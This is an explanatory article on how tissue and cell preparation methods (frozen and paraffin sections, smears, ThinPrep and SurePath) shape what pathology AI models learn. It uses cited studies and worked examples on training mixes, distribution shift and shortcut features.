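# Sample preparation, training data and the accuracy of medical image AI

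## How a sample becomes an image, and what a model learns from it

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, and cytologists do the same with loose cells. A technician first preserves the sample, puts it on a glass slide and stains it, because unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The way the sample gets onto the slide is called its preparation type. A laboratory can freeze a piece of tumour and slice it within minutes (a frozen section), or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax over a day or so (a paraffin section, often called FFPE). It can smear loose cells straight onto the glass, or rinse them into a preservative first (liquid-based cytology). Scanners turn the slides into digital images, and AI models trained on those images detect cancer, grade it and count cells.

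Models often don't do best on the clearest slides. Durkee, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of biopsy fixation and staining panel design*, trained neural networks to find immune cells in fluorescence images of kidney biopsies from people with lupus. The experts who outlined the cells by hand found the paraffin samples clearer and the frozen ones more ambiguous. Yet the network trained on frozen samples found 87% of the cells in frozen test images and only 80% in paraffin ones. The loss was modest, and specificity, which tracks false alarms, improved slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85. It is more familiar for models trained on paraffin to do poorly on frozen tissue. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology*, note that such models often falter, while pathologists are nearly as accurate on frozen sections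 as on paraffin.

In cytology the gap can be much wider. ThinPrep and SurePath are the two main commercial systems for liquid-based cytology. *BMT*, which presents a collection of ThinPrep images, reports the results of an earlier experiment by the same group, *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Automated Cross-Preparation Diagnosis*. Every model trained on SurePath images was over 90% accurate on other SurePath images, but accuracy on ThinPrep images fell as low as 60.29%, even after the group tried to adapt the models.

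People manage the same change without much trouble. In *Comparing SurePath, ThinPrep, and conventional cytology as primary test method*, Rozemeijer, Penning and colleagues (2015) analysed about six million Dutch screening slides. Compared with conventional smears, SurePath led to 8% more detections of moderate or worse precancer, and ThinPrep made no clear difference. Those readers had years to get used to the new slides. *Increased accuracy of FNA-based cytological diagnosis of pancreatic lesions* describes something closer to a sudden switch. After a hospital moved to liquid-based slides, diagnoses were 90.2% accurate in the first 41 samples and 95.2% in the next 42. With so few samples, the difference could be chance, but the high initial accuracy makes a long relearning period unlikely.

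### Frozen and paraffin sections

A frozen section usually starts during an operation, when the surgeon needs to know whether a lump is cancer or whether tumour remains at the edge of the cut. A pathologist picks a piece of fresh tissue, sets it on a small holder and pours a gel around it. The holder goes into a cryostat, a refrigerated cabinet with a blade, where the water in the tissue turns to ice and makes it hard enough to slice. Freezing took three and a half minutes on average in the 45 cases that Sharma, Somal and colleagues (2026) followed in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimal Cutting Temperature (OCT) Compound and Water*. A technician then cuts the tissue 6 to 8 microns thick and stains it with a rapid version of haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard pair of dyes. Haematoxylin colours nuclei blue, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. The process takes 20 to 30 minutes from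 receipt of the tissue to diagnosis, according to *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, and scanning adds another three to nine.

Preparing frozen sections quickly causes visible flaws in the tissue. Ice crystals make holes in the tissue and its nuclei, and the slice can fold or trap air bubbles. Drying swells the nuclei and blurs their chromatin, the DNA-bearing material whose texture pathologists use to judge malignancy. Sharma and colleagues saw extensive freezing artefacts in 38% of cases prepared with the usual gel, yet every frozen diagnosis matched the final one.

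A paraffin section is slow to prepare. Formalin stops decay by locking the tissue's proteins together. Because wax and water don't mix, baths of increasingly strong alcohol then replace the water, xylene replaces the alcohol, and molten paraffin replaces the xylene. *Green tea (Camellia sinensis (L.) Kuntze) nanoemulgel promotes buccal mucosal ulcer repair*, a wound-healing experiment, describes a day in formalin and a 20-hour cycle through the baths. The technician then cuts slices 3 microns thick and floats them on warm water before lifting them onto the slide. *Deep Learning-based Frozen Section to FFPE Translation* (2021) puts the total at 12 to 48 hours, far too long for a patient on the operating table.

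Winter, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Histomorphological Quality and Quantitative Cell Assessment*, measured how much the extra time spent on paraffin embedding improves the sections. They took pairs of biopsies from healing wounds on two pigs, froze one of each pair, embedded the other in paraffin, and cut both at 5 microns. Graders judged 89% of the paraffin sections clearly recognisable, against 44% of the frozen ones. About 77% of the paraffin sections were intact, against 22% of the frozen ones, most of which had torn. The graders also counted about half as many lymphocytes per field in the frozen sections, probably because they couldn't tell crowded cells apart. They inevitably knew which method they were looking at, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

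Paraffin preparation also distorts tissue, by shrinking it. *Shrinkage of Nasal Mucosa and Cartilage During Formalin Fixation* collects figures ranging from under 10% in liver to 24–36% in lung. Durkee and colleagues found that T cells, a kind of lymphocyte, covered less than half the area in paraffin that they covered in frozen tissue, and that cells were closer together. Winter and colleagues report a difference in the opposite direction, citing their own earlier work in which airway walls were thinner in frozen sections than in paraffin. The two results may not conflict, since Winter's concerns airway walls and Durkee's concerns individual cells, which also tend to swell when frozen. Durkee's result is the more relevant one for a model that works on cells.

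The small, crisp nuclei that make a paraffin section easy for a person to read are unlike anything in a training set made only of frozen sections. Poor slides may be useful in training. Winter and colleagues cite work by Gorman and colleagues in which models trained on frozen sections handled artefacts better, and generalised better to other preparations, than models trained on paraffin alone.

### Smears and liquid-based slides

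In cervical screening, a clinician brushes or scrapes cells from the cervix. For a conventional smear, the clinician wipes them directly onto a slide. This is cheap and needs no machine, but *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as uneven, with clumps, overlapping layers, and blood and mucus hiding some of the cells.

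The first automated system, the Cytoanalyzer of 1957, flagged clumps of blood cells and overlapping normal cells as abnormal and was right 36.6% of the time, according to *A screening assistance system for cervical cytology of squamous cell atypia*. ThinPrep and SurePath, slide preparations that now cause errors in some models, came partly out of a 1990s effort to make slides with less overlap for automated screening.

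With ThinPrep, the clinician rinses the brush in a methanol-based preservative and throws the brush away. In the laboratory, a processor sucks the liquid through a polycarbonate membrane, which holds back the cells. *Role of Liquid-Based Cytology in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* describes how the processor then reverses the pressure to push the cells onto the glass slide. With SurePath, the brush head stays in the vial, in an alcohol-based fluid that also contains a little formaldehyde. The laboratory spins the sample in a centrifuge, uses a density gradient (a liquid that gets denser towards the bottom) to separate the cells from debris, and lets the cells settle onto the slide under gravity.

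Sultana and colleagues write that ThinPrep flattens cell clusters and breaks them up, while SurePath keeps larger, more three-dimensional ones. *The usefulness of liquid-based cytology for endoscopic ultrasound-guided tissue acquisition*, which covers pancreatic samples, partly contradicts this. It describes large clumps on ThinPrep slides, and both scattered single cells and large three-dimensional masses on SurePath slides. Both papers describe more depth in SurePath samples, and the pancreatic one adds that nuclei look larger on ThinPrep. Cluster size may well depend on the organ.

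Depth matters because most scanners focus on a single plane, and cells above or below it blur. In *Effect of specimen processing technique on cell detection and classification*, Maruyama, Sakabe and colleagues used cultured cells to separate the effect of preparation from differences between patients. They grew four cancer cell lines, split each batch in two, and prepared one half by a manual SurePath method and the other in a cytocentrifuge, which spins cells flat onto the glass. Both halves got the same Papanicolaou stain. The cytocentrifuge gave flat cells of varied size with clear detail inside the nucleus, while SurePath gave small, rounded cells with indistinct boundaries between nucleus and cytoplasm.

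### From slide to answer

A whole-slide image can hold billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual solution, which they used for CRISP, their model for frozen sections. CRISP is a foundation model, meaning a large image model pretrained on many unlabelled slides and then reused for many tasks.

Software first finds the tissue, discards the blank glass and cuts what is left into square tiles, in this case 512 pixels or 128 microns on a side. A typical slide gives between 500 and 50,000 tiles, by the count in *CellDX AI Autopilot* (2026). A network called an encoder then turns each tile into a list of numbers, its features. CRISP produces 2,560 numbers per tile; the four foundation models in *nnMIL* (2025) produce between 1,024 and 2,560. Finally an aggregator combines the tiles into one answer for the slide. In the attention method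 that Zhao and colleagues used, the aggregator gives each tile *k* a weight *a*ₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the slide's features as a weighted sum of the tile features *h*ₖ:

*z* = Σ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ

A last layer turns *z* into a score for each possible diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Classification* reviews a simpler method from Li and colleagues, who sorted each tile of a thyroid frozen section into benign, uncertain or malignant and then used the counts to classify the slide. This gave the right category for 216 of 259 slides.

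Training usually uses diagnoses only at the aggregation step. CRISP's encoder was trained without them. Software made two altered versions of the same tile, and training adjusted the network until its outputs for the two agreed. Nothing in that procedure separates patterns caused by disease, such as the coarse chromatin of a cancer cell, from patterns caused by preparation, such as holes left by ice. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could tell which slide a prostate tile came from 81–90% of the time, using the features that seven foundation models produced. *HERO* (2026) points out that any model built on such features inherits whatever information they contain about the hospital, scanner or stain.

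The aggregator is also prone to learning coincidences, according to *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025), because it has to find a few informative tiles among tens of thousands using only the slide's diagnosis. If most of the cancer slides in a training set happened to be frozen, ice-crystal holes would be a good clue to cancer, and training would reinforce the aggregator's reliance on them.

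### How researchers score a model

Suppose a test set has 1,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer. A model flags 90 of the cancer slides and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 benign ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all slides classified correctly | 90% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of cancers flagged | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of benign slides not flagged | 90% |
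| Precision | Share of flagged slides that have cancer | 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.64 |

Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one class dominates. Here, calling every slide benign would also give 90% accuracy. All five numbers depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the model scores a random cancer slide above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

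Models with similar AUCs can still differ widely in how many false positives they produce. In a trial on 2,071 surgical patients, Zhao and colleagues found CRISP's AUC only 3.2–5.9% higher than Virchow2's, the general model they had adapted to make it. With the threshold set to catch 95% of positives, CRISP's specificity was 0.809 and Virchow2's was 0.495. Out of 100 negative cases, CRISP would therefore wrongly flag about 19 and Virchow2 about 50.

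This matters when comparing a model's results on the preparation type it was trained on (a matched test) with its results on a different type (a cross-preparation test). If switching from paraffin to frozen sections added 0.2 to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but benign slides would cross the old threshold and specificity would fall sharply.

### Preparation and what comes with it

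Preparation is only part of the path from patient to image, which Walker (2022), in *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images*, traces from needle sampling through fixing, embedding, cutting, staining and scanning. Each stage varies. The stain sets the colours, though Sultana and colleagues note that even the acidity of local tap water can alter them. The scanner sets the pixel size and the focus. Specimen type also matters, because a thin needle biopsy and a slice of a whole organ can go through identical processing and still show very different amounts of tissue. Each laboratory has its own habits in all of these, so images from two laboratories can differ in several ways at once. Recolouring an image can correct some of the differences in stain or scanner, but it can't restore a shrunken cell to its original size.

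A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023) write it as *P*ˢ(*X*,*Y*) ≠ *P*ᵗ(*X*,*Y*), where *X* is the image, *Y* is the label, and *s* and *t* mark the training data and the new data. They classify sample preparation as a cause of covariate shift, in which the images change. A new preparation often also brings a prior shift, a change in how common each diagnosis is. For example, surgeons request frozen sections for particular kinds of patient, so the mix of diagnoses differs.

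The training mix is the share of each preparation type in the training data. The type with the largest share is the majority preparation, and the others are minority preparations. Working out the mix requires knowing how each slide was made, and 24 of the 28 cervical datasets that Sultana and colleagues reviewed include this information.

Confounding means that two factors vary together, so nobody can separate their effects. In the raw Dutch screening data, for example, the odds of finding CIN II, a moderate precancer, were 47% higher with ThinPrep than with conventional smears. Adjusting for calendar year alone cut that to 5%. Laboratories had reduced conventional smears from 94% of tests in 2000 to 2% in 2011, so comparing the two methods largely meant comparing earlier years with later ones. Researchers can also create confounding on purpose to study its effects. *A Distributional Robustness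 Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes 11 versions of a prostate training set drawn from two hospitals, ranging from no link between hospital and diagnosis to a complete one. With a complete link, a model could get every training slide right just by recognising the hospital.

The lupus experiment has the same problem on a small scale. Durkee and colleagues imaged their frozen samples on one microscope and their paraffin samples on a newer one with finer pixels. A T cell 10 microns wide in frozen tissue would span a little over 70 pixels on the first microscope. After shrinking by the 30% they measured, it would span about 66 on the second. Because the finer pixels nearly cancel the shrinkage, apparent cell size may have changed less than it would have from preparation alone. However, the frozen test images could come from biopsies already in the training set, which probably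 raised the frozen score and widened the gap. The fall from 87% to 80% therefore can't be attributed to preparation alone, and the true effect of preparation could be larger or smaller.

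## Theory: why the training mix decides which preparation a model reads best

Training adjusts a model until its average error on the training images is as low as it can get. If a share *a* of the images come from preparation A and the rest from preparation B, that average is

*a* R_A + (1 − *a*) R_B

where R_A and R_B are the model's error rates on the two preparations. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the same weighted sum for any number of groups, and *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses it for mixtures of text and image sources. With *a* at 0.9, cutting the error on A by one point lowers the average as much as cutting the error on B by nine. So when a change helps one preparation and harms the other, training settles close to whatever suits A.

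Raising A's share of the training mix can't make the model with the lowest average error worse on A. If the new model were worse on A, it would have to make up for that by doing better on B. But the old mix gave B more weight, so the new model would have had a lower average error on that mix too, and training would already have picked it. This holds for any type of model, provided that training finds the lowest average error and there are enough images to estimate it well. Neural networks only roughly meet those conditions. Raising A's share lowers the error on A and raises the error on B, or leaves either unchanged, but the error on A may still be the higher of the two.

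### One cut-off for two preparations

Suppose a model measures one feature of each cell, such as how large and dark the nucleus looks, and calls the cell malignant if the result is above a cut-off. Half the cells are malignant, and the measurements for benign and malignant cells each follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. In preparation A, benign cells average 0 and malignant cells average 2. In preparation B, every measurement is one unit higher, so the averages are 1 and 3. A could be paraffin and B frozen tissue, where nuclei swell.

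The best cut-off *t* is the point where moving it any further stops paying, because the benign cells it would newly clear equal the malignant cells it would newly miss. With 90% A, and φ for the standard bell curve, this happens when

0.9 φ(*t*) + 0.1 φ(*t* − 1) = 0.9 φ(*t* − 2) + 0.1 φ(*t* − 3)

which gives *t* ≈ 1.08. Other mixes give other cut-offs:

| Share of A in training | Best single cut-off | Error on A | Error on B |
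|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 15.9% | 24.8% |
| 70% | 1.27 | 16.7% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 1.92 | 24.8% | 15.9% |

B is no harder than A here, since a model trained only on B would also get 15.9% of B wrong. The 90% A model does worse on B only because its cut-off is in the wrong place. It flags 47% of benign B cells and misses only 3% of malignant ones. The AUC is 0.92 on both preparations, so comparing AUCs would not reveal the problem.

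The frozen-trained lupus network found fewer cells on paraffin but also raised fewer false alarms, a similar pattern in the other direction. If its scores followed bell curves too, moving the cut-off to restore the old false alarm rate would have raised detection on paraffin from 80% to about 83%. A misplaced cut-off would then explain a little under half of the fall from 87% to 80%.

An even training mix isn't always better. If 90% of a hospital's slides are A, switching from a training mix that is 90% A to an even one raises the hospital's overall error from 16.8% to 18.8%.

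A model that could recognise the preparation could use a cut-off of 1 for A and 2 for B, and get 15.9% wrong on both, whatever the training mix. The trade-off in the table therefore comes from using one rule for both preparations. A cell that measures 1.5 has a 73% chance of being malignant in A but a 27% chance in B, so no single cut-off is best for both. In the strict terminology that Walker sets out, this is concept shift, a change in what an image implies about the diagnosis. Under strict covariate shift, the images change but what they imply about the diagnosis stays the same, so one sufficiently flexible rule could serve both preparations. Walker adds that researchers now use "covariate shift" loosely enough to cover both kinds of shift.

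A network can probably recognise the preparation easily. Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, found that features from pathology foundation models separated two hospitals much more clearly than they separated cancer grades. But the network still needs diagnosed examples of B to learn B's cut-off, and a training set that is 90% A has few of them.

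### When the minority preparation comes out ahead

Suppose instead that B's measurements are only 0.3 units higher than A's and have half the spread, so benign and malignant cells overlap much less in B. With 90% A in training, the best cut-off is about 1.05. The model misclassifies about 16% of A and only 4% of B, although B is a tenth of the training set.

The next table varies the shift and the spread separately, with 90% A throughout.

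| Preparation B | Error on A | Error on B | Lowest possible error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 1, same spread | 15.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| Shifted by 1, half the spread | 16.2% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Shifted by 0.3, same spread | 15.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Shifted by 0.3, half the spread | 15.9% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The second row is the surprising one. B is intrinsically far easier than A, with a lowest possible error of 2.3%, and the model still does worse on it because the cut-off is so badly placed. Being common in training and being easy are separate causes, and they can pull against each other. Writing R* for the lowest possible error on a preparation, and E for the extra error from using a rule that doesn't quite fit it,

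R_B − R_A = (R*_B − R*_A) + (E_B − E_A)

The first bracket is about ease and the second about the training mix. The minority preparation has the lower error when its advantage in the first bracket outweighs its handicap in the second. Even in the last row, the handicap raises B's error from a possible 2.3% to 3.7%.

A preparation is "easy" here if benign and malignant cells differ clearly in the features the model uses. A pathologist may find a preparation clearer because the tissue is intact or the edges are sharp, even if these qualities don't help the model separate the two classes. Researchers could estimate the first bracket by training a separate model on each preparation, using the same number of slides for each.

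### What anyone can promise about an unfamiliar preparation

Those examples assume that somebody knows exactly how the preparations differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a model can do on a new kind of data when nobody has labelled any of it. They call the training data the source (S) and the new data the target (T). For every model *h* of a given type, with 95% probability,

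ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D* + 4√[(2*v* log 2*m* + log 40) / *m*] + λ

The left side is the error on the new preparation. On the right:

- ε_S(*h*) is the error on the preparation the model was trained on.
- *D* is the divergence between the preparations. Take two models of the same type and count how often they disagree with each other on source images, and then on target images. *D* is twice the largest difference between those rates that any pair of models can produce, so it runs from 0 to 2. Measuring it takes no diagnoses.
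- The square root allows for estimating *D* from only *m* unlabelled images of each preparation. The symbol *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. The term shrinks as *m* grows.
- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model of this type could achieve.

The theorem covers yes-or-no diagnoses and assumes that each set of images is an independent random sample. It doesn't assume that similar-looking cells have the same diagnosis in both preparations. Differences in their diagnoses make λ larger, and measuring λ requires diagnoses for the target.

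For the single cut-off trained on A alone, with unlimited images, the four terms are 15.9%, 24.2%, zero and 37.5%. They add up to a limit of 78%, but the true error on B is 26.1%, so the limit is too loose to forecast accuracy. It also can't predict a reversal, because the terms after the first are never negative, which keeps the limit for the new preparation at or above the error on the old one.

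The advice to measure divergence still holds. Ben-David and colleagues estimated it by training a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. On Amazon reviews, this estimate tracked how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from one type of product to another. It's less informative in pathology, where hospitals are so easy to tell apart that *D* may be close to its maximum. Half of *D* would then be close to 100%, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. A model can still work in that case, as the two-cut-off model does by relying on the preparations being easy to tell apart.

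The same paper also covers the case of a laboratory with some labelled target data and a lot of labelled source data. Past a certain number of labelled target examples, adding any amount of source data makes the guarantee worse. The threshold is *v*/Δ², where Δ combines the last three terms of the bound. With *v* = 1,601 and Δ = 0.715, values close to those for the Amazon reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. The same reasoning applies to slides. More paraffin sections reduce random error but don't remove the difference between paraffin and frozen tissue, so a laboratory with enough frozen sections should train on those alone. The figure of 3,130 doesn't apply to slides, because a deep network is far more flexible than a word-counting model and its threshold would be too high to be useful.

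### How error falls as slides accumulate

The cut-off table assumes unlimited data, so the shares matter and the counts don't. Real datasets are small enough for counts to matter a great deal. Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law for the error on group *g*, which here can be a preparation type:

R_g ≈ σ_g² *n_g*^(−p) + τ_g² *n*^(−q) + δ_g

The first term falls as the training set gains slides from that preparation (*n_g*). The second falls as it gains slides of any kind (*n*), because every slide helps a model learn what a nucleus looks like. The last, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data there is. Rolf and colleagues take this form from cases they can solve exactly. In one, two groups share slopes in a linear model but have different intercepts, much like having a separate cut-off for each preparation. Every slide helps to estimate the slopes, but only slides from group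 *g* help to estimate its intercept.

As an invented example, suppose σ² is 3 and *p* is ½ for both preparations, the second term is equal for both, and 90% of 10,000 slides are A. The first term adds 3.2 points of error on A and 9.5 on B, so B ranks higher only if its δ is at least 6.3 points lower than A's. With 100,000 slides in the same proportions, the required advantage drops to 2 points. The order can therefore flip as a dataset grows, even if the mix stays the same. With a single shared cut-off, more slides in the same proportions would not change the gap. Comparing the gap at two dataset sizes would therefore help to distinguish a shortage of examples from a rule that can't fit both preparations.

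The law also gives the training mix that minimises average error. If group *g* will make up a share γ_g of the slides the model is used on, its share of that mix is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). For a preparation that makes up 10% of a hospital's slides, with the same σ and *p* as before, this is 19% of the training set. The share is higher than 10% because an extra slide reduces a preparation's error more when the training set has few slides of it.

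The recommendation assumes that the exponents are the same for every group, that each group has a minimum number of examples, and that data from other groups never does harm. These assumptions don't hold up very well. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, the exponents differed between groups. The fits were also unstable. In one test, they fitted the law to 5,000 book reviews from two genres, then used it to choose the mix for a new set of 40,000 that would minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. Over ten repeats, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Although the formula explains well why accuracy is lower for small groups, it is a poor way to plan a dataset from a pilot sample.

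*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026), which is mostly about language models, suggests a further reason why models read minority data less accurately. It treats a model as having room for a limited number of skills. It assumes that different kinds of data share common skills but have their own rare ones, so the rare skills compete for space. In the simplest version, no skills are shared and the error on each preparation is inversely proportional to the space it gets. If 90% of the data comes from preparation A and the rest from B, the average error is lowest when A gets three quarters of the space, which makes the error on B three times that on A. Doubling the model's size would halve both errors but leave this ratio unchanged. The full theory also accounts for how often each skill appears in training, which shifts the best mix towards whichever kind of data is harder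 to learn. It predicted good mixes for larger language models from smaller ones. Whether microscope images have this structure is an open question, though it seems plausible that recognising nuclei and glands is a shared skill and recognising ice-crystal holes is not.

In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that one true rule links features to labels in every source, and that the sources differ only in how much each feature varies and how noisy the labels are. Each source then contributes information in proportion to its number of examples divided by its noise, mostly about the features that vary most within it. Under the right conditions, adding a second source makes error fall at a faster rate than it would with either source alone. If frozen and paraffin sections did share one rule, paraffin would help most with features that hardly vary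 in the frozen set. The cut-off example breaks that assumption, since A and B need different cut-offs. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jagadeesan and others on sources labelled according to different objectives, where progress slows at large dataset sizes.

They also cite a model by Medvedev and others in which the best training proportions differ from those of the test data. This matches one conclusion of Rolf and colleagues, that copying the mix a hospital sees in practice is rarely optimal.

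### When the mix hardly matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that only some differences between groups of images call for a balanced training set. They fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its training set included any. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set left them out.

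The proposed explanation depends on how far apart the groups lie in the model's features once the diagnosis is held fixed. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the share of images that fall in any one region of feature space, from 0 for identical groups to 1 for completely separate ones. If two models use the same features and differ only in the mix that trained their last layer, their accuracies on a group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. If benign frozen cells have similar features to benign paraffin cells, and the same is true of malignant cells, the mix can't matter much.

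The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a large ε allows the mix to matter but doesn't prove that it does. In the experiments, separation correlated with sensitivity to the mix, including when the researchers trained whole networks. Three common explanations accounted for the sensitivity less well: a group being rare in the original training data, the model starting out poor on it, and an uneven balance of diagnoses within it. The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. Forcing the groups 13% closer together reduced the effect of the mix to zero, but the effect was already tiny.

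Alloula and colleagues found that differences in how an image was made, such as the X-ray view, separated groups more than age or sex did. In two radiology foundation models, balancing the imaging differences raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing gender or race did very little. Preparation type is also a difference in how an image was made, so it probably matters too, although they tested no microscope slides.

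### Shortcuts, and why extra data can hurt

When most of the cancer slides in the training data are frozen, the holes left by ice crystals become a clue to cancer. A clue that predicts the diagnosis in training but is unrelated to the disease is called a shortcut feature.

In the first example, B was shifted by 1. If the model can recognise the preparation and is trained on equal numbers of A and B cells, but 80% of the A cells and only 20% of the B cells are malignant, the best cut-offs move from 1 to 0.31 for A and from 2 to 2.69 for B. A cells are then classified as malignant on weaker evidence. Overall error falls from 15.9% to 11.2%, so the model looks better on any test set with the same make-up. But it now flags 38% of benign A cells and misses 38% of malignant B cells. At a hospital where half the cells in each preparation are malignant, its error would be 21.2%. Recognising the preparation,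 which reduced errors in the earlier example, causes the extra errors here. Using the base rates would be sensible if they were the same everywhere, but they depend on which patients a hospital freezes tissue from.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *When More is Less* that merely pooling two datasets can create this problem. They used four public collections of chest X-rays with very different rates of disease. For example, fluid around the lungs appeared in 40% of images in one collection and 6% in another. They trained models on one hospital's images, then on two hospitals' together, and tested both versions on images from both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When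 they held the total number of images constant, the figure was 51%.

This is surprising, because the added images came from one of the test hospitals and so made the training and test data more alike. The pattern of errors suggests that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. A model that relies on the hospital should improve on the groups that fit the rule "this hospital means disease" and get worse on the others, which happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The hospital was also easy to recognise, as a network could tell some pairs of collections apart with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Harder diagnoses may be more vulnerable. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are fairly easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia.

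One fix is to discard images until the disease is equally common in both sources. In the 47 harmful cases, this nearly always beat pooling without balancing, but it beat using one hospital alone in only 33. One reason is that discarding images leaves less training data. Theory suggests another reason. Balancing removes the overall link between source and diagnosis, but if a model can't identify the source perfectly from the image, the two can still be linked among images that look alike.

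Extra data can also hurt without any shortcut, by diluting the relevant images. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe adding a large dataset to a small one that resembles the test data more closely. In their simplest version, the distance between the training and test data is the average of the two datasets' distances, weighted by size. If 1,000 slides at a distance of 0.1 gain 9,000 more at 0.5, the average distance rises to 0.46. They prove that the distance can also rise under a broad family of other measures. A greater distance raises the upper limit on the error, as in Ben-David's theorem, while more data lowers it, and either effect can be larger. Dilution can't explain Compton's result, where the distance fell, but it fits cases such as a laboratory adding paraffin slides to the training data of a model it will use only on frozen sections.

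Rolf and colleagues found a case with features of both. Of the 16,965 skin images in their training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. This violates their scaling law's assumption that more data never hurts.

Shen and colleagues tested their idea on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, using models that predicted which patients would die. At one hospital, a model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. At another hospital, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network, so dilution may harm flexible models less. Similarity was only a rough guide, because its correlation with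 the change in AUC across all pairs of hospitals was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. A laboratory with a new batch of slides would still have to train with and without them to see whether they help.

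## Experiments on tissue: frozen sections and paraffin sections

Testing one model on one new preparation can't show whether a low score comes from the training mix or from slides that are harder to read. Most of the experiments on frozen and paraffin tissue date from 2018 to 2021, and most use The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American archive that holds both kinds of slide for many cancers.

### Moving a model in one direction

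Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018), in *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images*, trained a network on the archive's frozen lung sections. It sorted slides into normal lung and the two most common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. On frozen slides held out from the same archive, the AUC for each cancer was 0.97. The network agreed with the archive's diagnoses somewhat more closely than did any of three pathologists who read the same slides. Pathologists normally find paraffin sections clearer than frozen ones, but on 140 paraffin sections from a New York hospital, the network's AUC for adenocarcinoma was only 0.83.

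Besides being prepared differently from the training slides, the paraffin slides came from another hospital. Nearly every archive slide is all tumour or all normal lung, whereas the hospital's slides included blood clots, scars, cartilage and collapsed lung. The model sometimes labelled clots and inflamed areas as adenocarcinoma, and cartilage as squamous carcinoma. To limit these errors, a pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide, and the 0.83 comes from those regions alone.

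Moving a model to a new hospital can also lower its accuracy, even when none of the slides are frozen. The model in *An annotation-free whole-slide training approach to pathological classification of lung cancer types* had an AUC of 0.959 for adenocarcinoma on slides from its own source and 0.895 on the archive's paraffin slides, even after software had matched the colours. This drop is nearly half the size of Coudray's. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, which covers 22 studies of lung cancer models, found average AUCs from 0.746 to 0.999 for telling the types apart on outside data, so a score of 0.83 is unremarkable.

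The New York hospital's own frozen slides are the control, because a loss of performance on them can't come from preparation. Coudray and colleagues tested the model on 98 such slides and describe it as maintaining its performance. However, they say the same of the paraffin slides, so we can't tell from this how much of the fall in performance came from the hospital rather than the preparation.

They recovered most of the loss by training and testing at a lower magnification. Each tile was 512 pixels wide, which covers about a quarter of a millimetre of tissue at 20× and about a millimetre at 5×, or 16 times the area. On the hospital's biopsies, which were not frozen either, AUCs rose from 0.83–0.86 at 20× to 0.87–0.93 at 5×. They suggest this is because a tile that covers little tissue can consist entirely of something the model has never seen, such as a clot, while one that covers more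 usually includes some recognisable tumour or normal lung.

A second reason is probably that lowering the magnification blurs away chromatin texture and small ice-crystal holes, which differ between frozen and paraffin tissue, but leaves the arrangement of glands and cell nests visible. That arrangement seems to be enough to identify the tumour type, since the 5× and 20× models did about equally well on the archive's own slides.

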